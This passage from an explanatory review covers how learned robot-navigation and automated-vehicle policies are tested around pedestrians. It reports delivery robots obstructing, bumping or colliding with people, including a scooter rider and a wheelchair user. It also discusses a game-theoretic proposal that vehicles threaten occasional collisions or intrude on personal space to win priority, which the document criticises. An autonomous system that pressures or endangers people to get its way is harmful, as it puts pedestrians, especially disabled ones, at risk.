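| Conventional planner (MPPI) | 5/10 | 3/10 | 8/20 |

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such gaps. Take the two learned policies, and suppose they are equally good. Their 40 trials contain six failures, and under this assumption chance alone decides how many of the six fall to each policy. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability that the replay-trained policy gets at most one of the six failures is

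[C(20, 0) × C(20, 6) + C(20, 1) × C(20, 5)] ÷ C(40, 6) = (38,760 + 310,080) ÷ 3,838,380 ≈ 0.09.

The two-sided probability, which counts equally large gaps in either direction, is about 0.18, so two equally good policies would differ by at least this much in nearly one experiment in five. The same calculation gives about 0.0004 for 19 successes against the planner's 8, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. For 15 against 8, it gives about 0.05, which is borderline.

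If the learned policies' true success rates were 95% and 75%, a larger experiment with about 50 to 60 trials of each would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. In a separate simulator called Arena, the replay-trained policy succeeded in 130 of 160 runs and the policy trained with reactive pedestrians in 112. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. But Wang and colleagues selected one version of each policy for this test, so part of the gap may come from a lucky training run rather than the training method.

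Fisher's test assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of the same encounter may not be independent. If both runs of an encounter always ended the same way, each controller would effectively have faced only ten trials. Ten successes in ten against four in ten would still be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01), so the advantage over the planner probably holds. The replay-trained policy's failure rate is much less certain, because even with 20 independent trials, one failure is compatible with a true rate of up to 21.6%.

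The paper does not identify the walkers or report whether they knew which controller was running. A walker who distrusts a controller may give the robot more room, which could affect the counts. All three controllers shared a separate collision monitor, so the policy's 19 successes reflect both the policy and the monitor. The paper also doesn't divide the planner's 12 failures into close passes, collisions with obstacles and failures to arrive, so they can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

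The replay-trained policy failed once, indoors, when a person walked towards the robot and it could not get out of the way in time because its hardware limited it to 0.5 metres per second. In the simulated test clips it had averaged 1.28 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, moving 0.6 metres aside takes 1.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers more than 1.4 metres. At the top speed available in training, 1.3 metres per second, the same move takes less than half a second. The policy had therefore trained in conditions where it could start avoiding people later than the real robot safely could. This distribution shift in the robot's own abilities showed up within twenty trials.

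### Why the planner reacted late

MPPI treated each detected person as an occupied patch of the map and ignored their velocity. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and is 2 metres short of the point where a woman will cross its path. She is 4.8 metres to one side and walking at 1.2 metres per second, so both will reach that point in four seconds. But the map shows clear ground ahead, so going straight still scores best after one second and after two. If the planner responds only when she is within a metre of the robot's path, 0.8 seconds remain and the robot is about 40 centimetres from the crossing point. A policy that receives her velocity can slow the robot slightly at the start and let her pass.

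This matches the trials, in which the planner often held its course until a walker was close, while both learned policies slowed or moved aside earlier. But only the learned policies had the walkers' velocities. A conventional planner that projected each person's path a few seconds ahead might have closed much of the gap, but the trials did not include one. The 19 to 8 result is therefore good evidence that using velocity helps, but weaker evidence that learning does.

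### Pedestrians who give way and pedestrians who do not

Anyone who simulates pedestrians has to decide how the pedestrians respond to the robot. Pedestrians replayed from recordings ignore it. In the social-force model, imaginary forces pull each pedestrian towards a destination and push them away from other people and from the robot. Trajectron++ predicts each person's next movements from the recent paths of the people and the robot. Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy with each kind of pedestrian and tested every policy with all three. The percentages below are the shares of test clips that ended in a pedestrian collision.

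| Pedestrians in training | Tested with replayed | Tested with social-force | Tested with Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 4.4% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Social-force | 21.1% | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Trajectron++ | 5.7% | 2.3% | 5.2% |

The top row shows the same replay-trained policy throughout, so its collision rate falls by more than half because the pedestrians make way for it. The middle row is more worrying. A developer who trained and tested with social-force pedestrians would have measured a collision rate of 7.6% and had no warning that it nearly triples when people keep to their own paths. Presumably the policy had come to rely on people stepping aside.

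Knowing that the pedestrians cooperate is not enough to predict a collision rate. The replay-trained policy touched a person in 1.8% of runs in the video clips but 13.8% in Arena, which also uses social-force pedestrians. In Arena, the runs lasted longer, the robot moved more slowly, and some scenes had up to 14 pedestrians.

Unresponsive pedestrians can make a policy look worse than it is, because they will walk into a robot that has stopped, which most people would not do. Replay can also make a policy look better than it is, because the people in the videos had already reacted to the person filming. If a man stepped left to let the camera past, he also steps left for the simulated robot. This helps the robot as long as it stays near the original route, which the start and goal positions encourage. The reconstructed car scenes of Ren and colleagues have the same weakness.

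The simulator also counts collisions generously. When the researchers moved the robot's outline along the path of the person filming, the simulator registered a pedestrian collision in 21% of clips. The person filming presumably did not bump into people that often, so some of the simulated collisions must be close passes or errors in locating people. This makes the percentages more useful for comparing policies than for predicting contact on a pavement.

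Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, combined the two assumptions. Their simulated pedestrians are unaware of the robot in training, so the policy must do all the avoiding, but react to it in testing. The robot senses people with a lidar 15 centimetres above the floor, where it detects only shins, so the simulator, LegNav, gives each pedestrian two feet that step alternately. The policy receives the last three scans, from which it can infer movement. It reached its goal in 95.1% of test runs. In 3.3% the robot hit an obstacle or drove into a pedestrian in front of it, and in another 0.9% it had some other contact with a pedestrian, such as someone walking into it after it had stopped.

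Training with pedestrians who never give way is a sensible precaution, because the robot can't learn to rely on them moving aside. But testing with pedestrians who do give way is easier, and Vaglio and colleagues report no results with unaware pedestrians. In the video study, a policy's pedestrian collisions fell from 4.4% to 1.8% when pedestrians gave way, so LegNav's results could be noticeably worse among people reading their phones.

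Cooperative pedestrians can also hide freezing, because they walk around a stalled robot and its collision rate stays low. LegNav's yielding score is the share of time in which the robot is almost stationary while somebody is within 1.5 metres in front of it. DWA, a conventional planner, scored 64.5% and the learned policy 32.4%. But DWA ran out of time in 20.1% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the learned policy, and the researchers suspect that some of DWA's apparent yielding was freezing.

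The training penalties also reflect a judgement about who is to blame for a collision. The penalty is 50 points for driving into a pedestrian ahead, but 3.5 if the robot has stopped or the person comes from outside its frontal zone. The penalty for running out of time is 9, so the policy loses fewer points when someone walks into it than when it runs out of time. This is reasonable if the people nearby can see the robot and stop or step around it, though some people cannot do this.

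For the physical test, the team ran the policy on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, among five or six people walking indoors. They report that it succeeded "in several experiments" but do not say how many attempts or failures there were, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

### Collisions and obstructions on public pavements

Commercial delivery robots meet a much wider range of people. Their incidents show what happens to pavement robots in ordinary use, but are hard to attribute to learned policies because news reports seldom establish which parts of the software are learned, and remote operators sometimes steer.

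On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood. As he accelerated to get around it, the robot stopped abruptly and he ran into it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a reprinted Los Angeles Times story, Serve found that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had instead put the robot in his way. The full stop was the robot's fail-safe response to a person close by. Chaney said his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision. LegNav's rules would penalise this collision only lightly because the robot was stationary, even though the robot's own manoeuvres had caused it.

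The disability-rights lawyer Haben Girma (2020) quotes a 2019 account by Emily Ackerman, a power-wheelchair user who was crossing a four-lane street when a Starship robot occupied the kerb cut she needed. The robot never touched her, but she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the cut to get out of the road.

Other incidents involved people on foot. In Philadelphia in spring 2026, a 150-pound Avride robot bumped a 25-year-old woman from behind as she stood at a street corner in the evening, then came at her once or twice more. She was left with a scratch. Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the robot was completing a turn it had already begun (*An Uber delivery bot bumped into her*, 2026). In Arizona, a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship, alleging that a robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident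 With Nine Injuries*, 2026).

A light robot can also cause injuries without hitting anyone. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light and a bus driver braked hard. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), which cites Estonia's public broadcaster. Wilkins reports that Starship blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the robot's sensors. The severity depended on the bus's mass and speed, so a calculation based on the robot's weight would have badly underestimated it.

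In Chicago, a Serve robot and a Coco robot smashed the glass of bus shelters within three days in March 2026. Serve's chief executive explains in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) that all three sensors that should have detected the glass failed at once. Poor light hid the glass from the Coco robot's sensors, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. Nobody was hurt. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes how several Coco robots clogged a pavement in August when they changed route at the same time while leaving their station.

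### What a few able-bodied adults would have missed

A few healthy volunteers might have exposed the Philadelphia fault if one of them had stood at a corner with her back to a turning robot. They would probably not have exposed the kerb-cut problem, because people who can step onto the kerb half a metre further along hardly notice the obstruction. Volunteers who know they are in a trial may also keep out of the robot's way, as the developers described by Francis and colleagues did.

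The Chaney collision is harder to reproduce with people on foot. A walker can stop within a step or turn sideways to squeeze past a weaving robot, whereas a scooter is longer, needs room to turn and takes longer to stop. The collision also arose because the robot and the scooter rider were responding to each other, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. Replayed pedestrians cannot produce this pattern because they never respond to the robot.

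Neither of the two research papers mentions participants using wheelchairs or scooters, and neither system is designed to account for them. The video-trained policy receives each person's position and velocity but not their size, and its simulator treats everyone as a disc half a metre across. The system tracks only people and assumes that everything else is stationary. It might register a scooter rider as a small moving disc and the front of the scooter as a fixed obstacle that keeps appearing in new places. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that moving vehicles and bicycles can cause errors in the map.

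LegNav's policy learned to recognise walking legs in lidar readings, but a wheelchair appears as wheels and footrests. One of the paper's comparisons, though not about wheelchairs, suggests how much such a mismatch can matter. When the same network was trained on pedestrians simulated as plain discs and tested among pedestrians with legs, the share of runs in which it hit an obstacle or drove into someone rose from 3.3% to 24.5%. Nobody has measured the corresponding figure for wheelchairs, and trials with more people on foot would not provide it.

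The choice of participants can matter more than their number. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves a mobility scooter and the robot obstructs half of the riders it meets. Twenty encounters with randomly chosen passers-by would have about a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while five staged encounters with a scooter rider would have a 97% chance. Staged tests can also reveal problems with bus shelters and clusters of robots, but only if the testers think to include them. Coco's account of the August pile-up suggests that a trial with one robot would not have produced it.

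Finding rare faults takes much more driving than research trials provide. The replay-trained robot dog covered roughly 190 metres in its 20 trials. Coco and Serve robots logged nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago pavements in 2025, and the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a reprinted Chicago Tribune story. The delivery robots travelled about 250,000 times as far as the robot dog. If a handful means five, they had one reported incident about every 6,000 miles.

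By contrast, a petition to pause the programme had collected over 350 incident reports from residents by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), or about one for every 86 miles. Neither count measures how often the robots fail. Nobody has verified the residents' reports, which came through a campaign against the robots and may include duplicates. The companies' permit requires them to report injuries, according to CBS News. That may leave out cases such as a wheelchair user who waits in the road for a robot to move but isn't hurt. Injuries can also be disputed. One man said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot, while the company said he had walked away with no visible marks.

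Few official records exist elsewhere. Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours, and Avride reported the Philadelphia one, the first officially reported in the state. But the woman spent about half a day and made perhaps ten phone calls trying to complain, and the state's consumer-protection office sent her to a city agency that does not regulate the robots. The Philadelphia Inquirer could find no federal agency that collects such reports. The US road-safety regulator does not count pavement robots as motor vehicles, so they have no national incident rate.

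Chicago's records also include harm to the robots. They list three Serve robots as "flipped" in December 2025, one of them during a delivery. Neither research team describes a trial in which a pedestrian tried to stop the robot.

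## People contesting priority with a slow autonomous vehicle

At the University of Lincoln, Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, asked 27 volunteers to walk repeatedly across the path of a self-driving vehicle and decide each time whether to go first. The vehicle used a neural network to detect the walker, but it set its speed with a rule from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on someone else's choice, rather than a learned driving policy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about learned driving, but it shows how people treat a vehicle when they know how it behaves, and how safety precautions affect their behavior.

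### Why a vehicle that always yields may stop making progress

Most automated vehicles stop for anyone in their path. Once people notice this, they have little reason to wait, since stepping out saves time and seems safe. If everyone on a busy street stepped out, the vehicle would yield to one person after another and never get through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The term also covers robots that stall because their planning software is too cautious, but here the vehicle stalls because people have learned that it will yield.

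People have a clear incentive to contest priority with the vehicle, but there is less evidence that they do. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, analysed about 23 hours of video from driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Of the 516 interactions they classified, only five involved someone testing the shuttle. In two of these, middle-aged men jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop. In 37 other interactions, people stopped to let the shuttle pass, including nine at zebra crossings where they should have had priority.

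A later paper, *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021), cites the shuttle trials as showing that people deliberately stepped out about once every three hours, but Madigan and colleagues put the rate at once every 4.8 hours. Their three-hour figure is for near misses, and it also looks wrong, because 14 near misses in 23 hours is one every 1.7 hours.

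Five incidents could still understate the problem. Many of the people in the videos had met a shuttle only once or twice, so they had little chance to learn how it behaves. People also crossed ahead of the shuttles 186 times, and a video cannot show how many of them were counting on the shuttle to stop. *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?* (Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau, 2021) also reports that road users failed to give way to shuttles in Norwegian pilots.

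### Sequential Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each decides whether to swerve. Each would prefer the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) extends this single decision into a series of decisions for crossing encounters, in a model called Sequential Chicken.

The pedestrian and the vehicle each move along a line of boxes towards the point where their paths meet. Each turn, both simultaneously choose SLOW (one box) or FAST (two boxes). They can't swerve, signal or stop completely. In the Lincoln version, they collide if both are in the last two boxes, numbered 1 and 0, at the same time. The model measures all penalties in seconds. Slowing down loses time, and a collision gives each player a fixed penalty of C seconds. A person for whom C is 100 would accept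 a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a certain collision.

Suppose a turn lasts one second, C is 3, and both players are three boxes from the meeting point. We can count the seconds each one loses compared with an unobstructed crossing. If one goes FAST and the other SLOW, the faster one passes first and loses nothing, while the other loses one second. If both go FAST, they collide in box 1. If both go SLOW, they reach box 2, and every possible next move makes them collide. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell:

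| | Vehicle FAST | Vehicle SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian FAST | −3, −3 | 0, −1 |
| Pedestrian SLOW | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |

Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but they have no way to agree on who goes first. In the model, both therefore choose at random, with odds that give neither a reason to change. If the vehicle goes SLOW with probability q, the pedestrian expects to lose 3(1 − q) seconds by going FAST and (1 − q) + 3q seconds by going SLOW. These are equal when q = 2/5, so each player yields with 40% probability and expects to lose 1.8 seconds.

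That result helps solve the turn before. If both players are four boxes away and both go SLOW, they arrive at the game above, so −1.8 goes in that cell of the earlier table. In general, with the vehicle y boxes away and the pedestrian x boxes away, the value of the game is

v(y, x) = value of the table [v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2); v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2)],

with the cost of time included. The calculation always ends because both players keep moving forward. Working backwards under these simplified rules gives the probability that each player yields on a given turn:

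| Distance of both players | C = 3 seconds | C = 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 boxes | 1% | 53% |
| 8 boxes | 7% | 58% |
| 6 boxes | 24% | 61% |
| 4 boxes | 53% | 66% |

People who dread a collision start yielding much further away. Researchers can therefore estimate C by recording where people slow down and finding the value that best reproduces those positions.

Fox and colleagues showed that when the players can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for both must leave some chance of a collision. In the simplified version here, for two evenly matched players who start far apart, that chance falls as C rises but never reaches zero. They collide in about one contest in five when C is 3 seconds, about one in 250 when C is 100 seconds, and fewer than one in a million when C is a million seconds.

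### 540 crossings at 0.2 metres per second

The Lincoln vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger. Its predecessor, a converted mobility scooter, could travel at 15 kilometres per hour (4.2 metres per second), but Soni and Fox limited OpenPodcar2 to 0.2 metres per second for the experiment. Twice a second, its computer estimated when the vehicle and the walker would reach the meeting point. If they were likely to arrive too close together, it chose at random between FAST and SLOW (half speed), using the model's probabilities.

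The walkers had to slow down too, or they would have crossed long before the vehicle arrived. They took small steps, placing one foot in each floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. Each was to make 20 crossings, starting six to eight metres from the meeting point. According to the printed instructions, the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. Because the number of crossings was fixed, people who wanted to leave early had a reason to hurry.

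A passenger in the vehicle held down a switch that cut power to the motors when released. This was the only protection against a collision, because the software removed walkers from the images used for route planning, so the planned path went straight through them. According to the participants' instructions, the passenger would abort a crossing if the participant was in danger, and the participant would then count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

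The 540 crossings produced 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive together. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 150 of these and eventually went first in 57%. After each crossing, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had gone first and further away if the vehicle had. This kept the contests close, but it also pushed the result towards an even split, however bold the pedestrians were. The 57% is therefore not a general measure of how often people go ahead of such a vehicle.

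The distance at which people slowed is more informative. Hardly anyone had yielded at four metres, but unless the vehicle yielded first, nearly everyone had by the time they reached its path. The model reproduced this S-shaped rise closely when C was 3 seconds. It fitted less well in the last metre, where it predicted about a one-half chance of yielding but almost everyone yielded. However, few people got that far without slowing.

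It is strange to treat being hit by a vehicle as no worse than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox write that in real traffic they would expect the equivalent loss to be something like millions of seconds, and one million seconds is more than eleven days.

### Why a collision seemed so cheap

Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding close approaches as well as contact. The model applies the same penalty whenever both players are in the collision boxes, whether or not they touch. If so, 3 seconds is a plausible estimate of the time people might well give up to avoid the discomfort of having a vehicle half a metre away, but it is weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid an injury.

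The participants may also have known that the vehicle would not hurt them. It moved at about one-seventh of normal walking speed, and its passenger could stop it with an emergency switch. Soni and Fox accept that this confidence may have lowered the estimate. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the participant later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the switch. Three stops in 540 crossings could hardly have changed the fitted value by themselves, but other participants may have relied on the switch without pushing far enough to make the passenger react.

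The instructions also mention no penalty for an aborted crossing beyond counting it as a failure, so someone eager to finish may have considered a "collision" no worse than losing a few seconds. The estimate could then be accurate for the experiment but useless for predicting behaviour on a road.

Earlier experiments from the same research group suggest that the laboratory setting explains the result. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reviews one in which pairs of people walked towards each other and negotiated who would pass first. Participants were again estimated to treat a collision as equivalent to losing about 3 seconds, though no vehicle was involved. Camara and Fox attribute this to the safe setting and the feeling of being in a competition. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara,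 Romano and colleagues, 2018), 16 people played Sequential Chicken as a board game and were found to care more about saving time than avoiding crashes. Collisions became more frequent when the winner of each game received two chocolates and the loser one, even though neither got any after a collision.

The vehicle's own policy may have lowered the estimate further. Soni and Fox's fit assumed that both players shared the same C, but they had programmed the vehicle with a C of 100 seconds. In the simplified calculation above, a player with that value yields about half the time at ten boxes, while one with a C of 3 almost never does. A walker who noticed during the 20 crossings how readily the vehicle yielded had good reason to keep going, even if they were quite afraid of a collision, and this would appear in the fit as low fear. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch, but they don't compare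 people's first crossings with their last, which would help show whether they had adapted.

The speed limit may have made the vehicle look more likely to yield than it was. Pedestrians often take a slow approach to mean that the driver is giving way, according to research reviewed in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026). Even FAST, at 0.2 metres per second, could have looked like yielding.

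The precautions at Lincoln were necessary, but they changed the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure. Test conditions can make people more cautious or bolder. The developers described by Francis and colleagues kept clear of their robots, whereas the Lincoln volunteers had reasons to be unusually bold. Recording more crossings under the same conditions would measure that boldness more precisely but not remove it, and a policy trained with simulated pedestrians modelled on these volunteers would face a distribution shift on the street.

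### Collisions in virtual reality

Virtual reality allows a test without an operator because a virtual car can't hurt anyone. Camara and colleagues gave 11 people headsets and asked them to cross a road as they would in everyday life. A virtual car approached from 40 metres away at 30 kilometres per hour and used Sequential Chicken to choose its speed, never slowing below 15 kilometres per hour. People crossed ahead of the car in only six of 55 recorded encounters.

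These participants were clearly more cautious than the volunteers in the laboratory games, but it is hard to determine how strongly they wanted to avoid a collision. The best fit gave a collision a penalty of 330 units and time no value. Camara and colleagues describe this as valuing a collision at 330 times the saving of one turn. But a turn lasted 0.02 seconds, so taken literally, a collision would be only as bad as losing 6.6 seconds. They also acknowledge that their data could barely distinguish a penalty of 330 from an infinite one.

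It is also unclear whether the possibility of a collision made people cautious. The virtual car travelled about 40 times as fast as the Lincoln vehicle, and people have good reason to treat a fast car differently. In another of the virtual experiments, set in a park, six people met a small vehicle that could slow to 4 kilometres per hour. They crossed first in 30 of 88 encounters (34%), compared with 9% in a similar experiment with the road car. Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower speed, though the vehicle's appearance and the surroundings also differed.

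A headset also removes the vehicle's physical presence. Camara and colleagues argue that participants feel real fear of being hit, but they still know that nothing solid is coming towards them. This matters most for measuring discomfort at close range, which Soni and Fox think their 3 seconds may represent. Virtual reality is probably better for studying whether people will step in front of a fast car, and a physical vehicle for studying how close they will let a slow one come. Repeating the Lincoln experiment in virtual reality at 0.2 metres per second, with and without a visible operator, would help separate the effect of the operator from the effect of speed.

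### Threatening a collision or coming too close

If a vehicle can only yield or drive on, Sequential Chicken solves the freezing robot problem by making the vehicle sometimes drive on when a person does not yield. Its developers, Camara and Fox, call deliberately provoking an occasional crash an "undesirable and unethical solution" in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*. In their 2022 review, they add that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated, because the programmers would have chosen in advance to let it happen. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision would mean about one collision a day if a large fleet contested priority a million times a day.

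The threat would also endanger people it may not deter. It works only on someone who sees the vehicle and understands that it may not stop. A small child may not understand this, and a blind pedestrian may not know the vehicle is there. Under the model, the party that would lose less in a collision also gets priority more often, which gives heavy vehicles an advantage. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), Fox told a British review of driving law that one car maker had shown interest in matching its cars' behaviour in these contests to its assertive, masculine brand.

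Others think vehicles should not contest priority at all. In the same review, Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, argued that automated vehicles must stop for people in the road in all circumstances and that existing offences can deal with those who obstruct traffic. GlobalSpec reports that Adam Millard-Ball, who has modelled these encounters with game theory, thinks cautious automated vehicles could encourage a shift towards neighbourhoods designed for walking. Always letting pedestrians go first would delay passengers, but it may make streets better for people on foot.

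Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare collision with a milder penalty that the vehicle could impose more often. They mention horns and jets of water, but have mainly explored intrusion on personal space. They use the anthropologist Edward Hall's boundaries of 0.45 metres for intimate space and 1.2 metres for personal space. A vehicle could keep moving slowly towards someone blocking it, enter their personal space and stop before touching them. In the worked example above, the penalty only has to exceed the one second a person loses by yielding, so discomfort worth 3 seconds would be enough.

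The Lincoln result therefore supports this proposal only if the 3 seconds measure discomfort. If they instead reflect confidence in the operator, or how little participants lost by failing a crossing, the experiment provides no evidence that a vehicle coming close would persuade people to move. Soni and Fox suggest that future models should assign separate penalties to close approaches and contact.

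Even if people dislike a close approach, the proposal has practical weaknesses. A wheelchair user stuck in the road by a blocked kerb cut would suffer the penalty without being able to move away. The vehicle would also have to stop reliably within a metre or so of a person, and if it stopped late, it would hit them. Camara and Fox note that the legal status of deliberately making members of the public uncomfortable is unclear. And once people learn that the vehicle always stops short, the discomfort may wear off and no longer deter them from walking in front of it.

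## One model car tested in simulation, mixed reality and the real world

Virtual reality tests put a real person in front of a simulated vehicle, but developers more often run real driving software in a simulated world. Researchers call the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding physical one the reality gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes an experiment in Munich that measured this gap by running one model car in four ways, from full simulation to a fully real track. Replacing simulated parts with real ones a step at a time helped the researchers find the cause when results differed. No pedestrian took part and the obstacles never moved, so the experiment tests how far simulated results carry over to a physical car, not how the car treats people.

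### Four ways to run the car

The vehicle was a Donkey Car, a small self-driving car built from an open-source design. It carried a camera and a depth sensor with a range of five metres. Four motion-capture cameras around the track followed reflective markers on the car and the obstacles, measuring their positions 100 times a second to within a millimetre.

The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained to copy human steering from nearly 180,000 camera images, all taken on the real track in the first room. The modular system used fixed rules to group the depth sensor's points into obstacles and planned a path around them. Because the modular system learned nothing from data, only the end-to-end results concern a learned policy.

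Each system could drive in four ways:

1. **Full simulation.** The computer generates the sensor readings and calculates how the car moves in response to each command.
2. **Real car, simulated sensors.** A physical car drives across the floor while the motion-capture system reports its position to the simulator. The simulator generates what the car's sensors would detect from there, and the driving system responds to those readings. This removes the actuation gap, the difference between how a simulated car and a real one respond to the same commands.
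3. **Mixed reality.** The physical car uses its own sensors, and the simulator adds virtual objects to their readings. It pastes each object over the camera image. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, because a nearer object hides whatever is behind it. This also removes most of the perception gap, the difference between simulated and real sensor readings.
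4. **Fully real.** The car, sensors, track and obstacles are all physical.

The actuation gap was large for some manoeuvres. The real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 metres, while the simulated car's radius was 81 centimetres smaller. For right turns the difference was only 16 centimetres, and the researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. Yet the paper reports a much lower average speed for the simulated car in the same test, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

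Most of these differences disappeared when the physical car drove with simulated sensors, as expected, since it was the same car receiving the same commands. Braking was an exception. The car needed 18 centimetres to stop in the real-world test, 16 in full simulation and 23 when the physical car was connected to the simulator. The researchers don't explain the extra distance, but at the car's speed of 0.43 metres per second, a delay of about 0.12 seconds would account for it. A test rig can therefore introduce its own errors, and errors in stopping distance are especially important when testing driving around pedestrians.

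The perception gap was even larger for the camera. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The mixed-reality score is high partly because most of each image comes from the real camera. The virtual objects were sometimes slightly out of place. With two obstacles side by side 1.6 metres away, the outlines of the virtual and real objects shared only 29% of the area they covered between them.

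### An obstacle on the bend

In the first room, a robotics laboratory, the track fitted into a square four metres across. The researchers began with an easy layout that had two obstacles on straight sections, where the car could detect them in good time. Both systems completed every run in all four modes, so this layout revealed no problem with the simulator.

They then moved one obstacle onto a bend and put the other just after it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane. The table shows failures out of total runs and includes a later test in a second room.

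| System and test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder layout | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Modular, harder layout | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| Modular, given true obstacle positions | 0/8 | not run | not run | 0/8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 | 0/3 |

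Simulation was wrong about both systems on the harder layout, in opposite directions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, defines a false alarm as a simulator reporting failures that do not occur in reality, and false confidence as a simulator missing failures that do. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but false confidence can put a faulty vehicle on the road.

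The end-to-end system produced the false alarm, leaving the lane in every simulated run and in none of the real ones. Switching from a simulated car to a physical one made no difference while the images were simulated, but the failures stopped when the car used its own camera, so the simulated images were the likely cause. The network had trained only on real images, which made the simulator a distribution shift for it. If simulated and real runs were equally likely to fail, all five failures would fall in the same group less than 1% of the time.

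Simulation gave false confidence in the modular system, which completed all eight simulated runs but on the real track hit an obstacle in two runs and left the lane in two more. The researchers attribute the real failures to the depth sensor detecting obstacles late. To check, they bypassed the sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car then completed all eight runs, which suggests that detection, rather than the planner, was at fault.

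If the true failure rates were equal, four failures in eight runs against none in eight would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The other runs on this layout strengthen the case. The modular system failed in eight of 16 runs when it relied on real depth readings and in two of 32 when it did not, a difference that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Both failures without real depth readings occurred when the physical car used simulated sensors, and in one of them the car hit a different obstacle from the one it hit in the real-world test. Perception therefore probably explains most of the failures, but perhaps not all.

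The 50% failure rate is also a rough figure. The researchers ran the real car until it had succeeded four times, which took eight runs, so the last run had to be a success. Four of the first seven runs failed, so the true failure rate may be a little higher.

Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every test, which is the experiment's most useful result. However, the exact match for the modular system was partly luck. Even if mixed reality reproduced the real track perfectly and the true failure rate was 50%, two sets of eight runs would give the same count only about one time in five. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from 16% to 84%.

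Comparing the car's paths is a stricter test than comparing the counts. The researchers used the Fréchet distance, the shortest leash that would let two walkers, one on each path, go from start to finish without turning back. For the end-to-end system on the harder layout, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality. Much of the simulation figure must come from runs that ended early. For the modular system, the distances were 1.37 and 0.84 metres, and even 0.84 metres is large on a four-metre track. Its mixed-reality runs also got further round the track before failing than its real ones. Mixed reality therefore reproduced the modular system's failure rate better than its driving.

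### The same policy in another room

The second room was larger, with more background clutter and a different floor colour. Its track had a new shape, thinner lane markings and no central line. The end-to-end system completed all three simulated runs but left the track in all three real ones, on average after little more than a third of the course. The simulated runs therefore failed to predict the system's real failures in this room, after producing a false alarm about it in the first.

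With only three runs in each setting, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 10% of the time. But the policy also failed in all three mixed-reality runs, which also used real camera images. In total, it failed in all six runs with real images and none of the three with simulated images, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 1% of the time.

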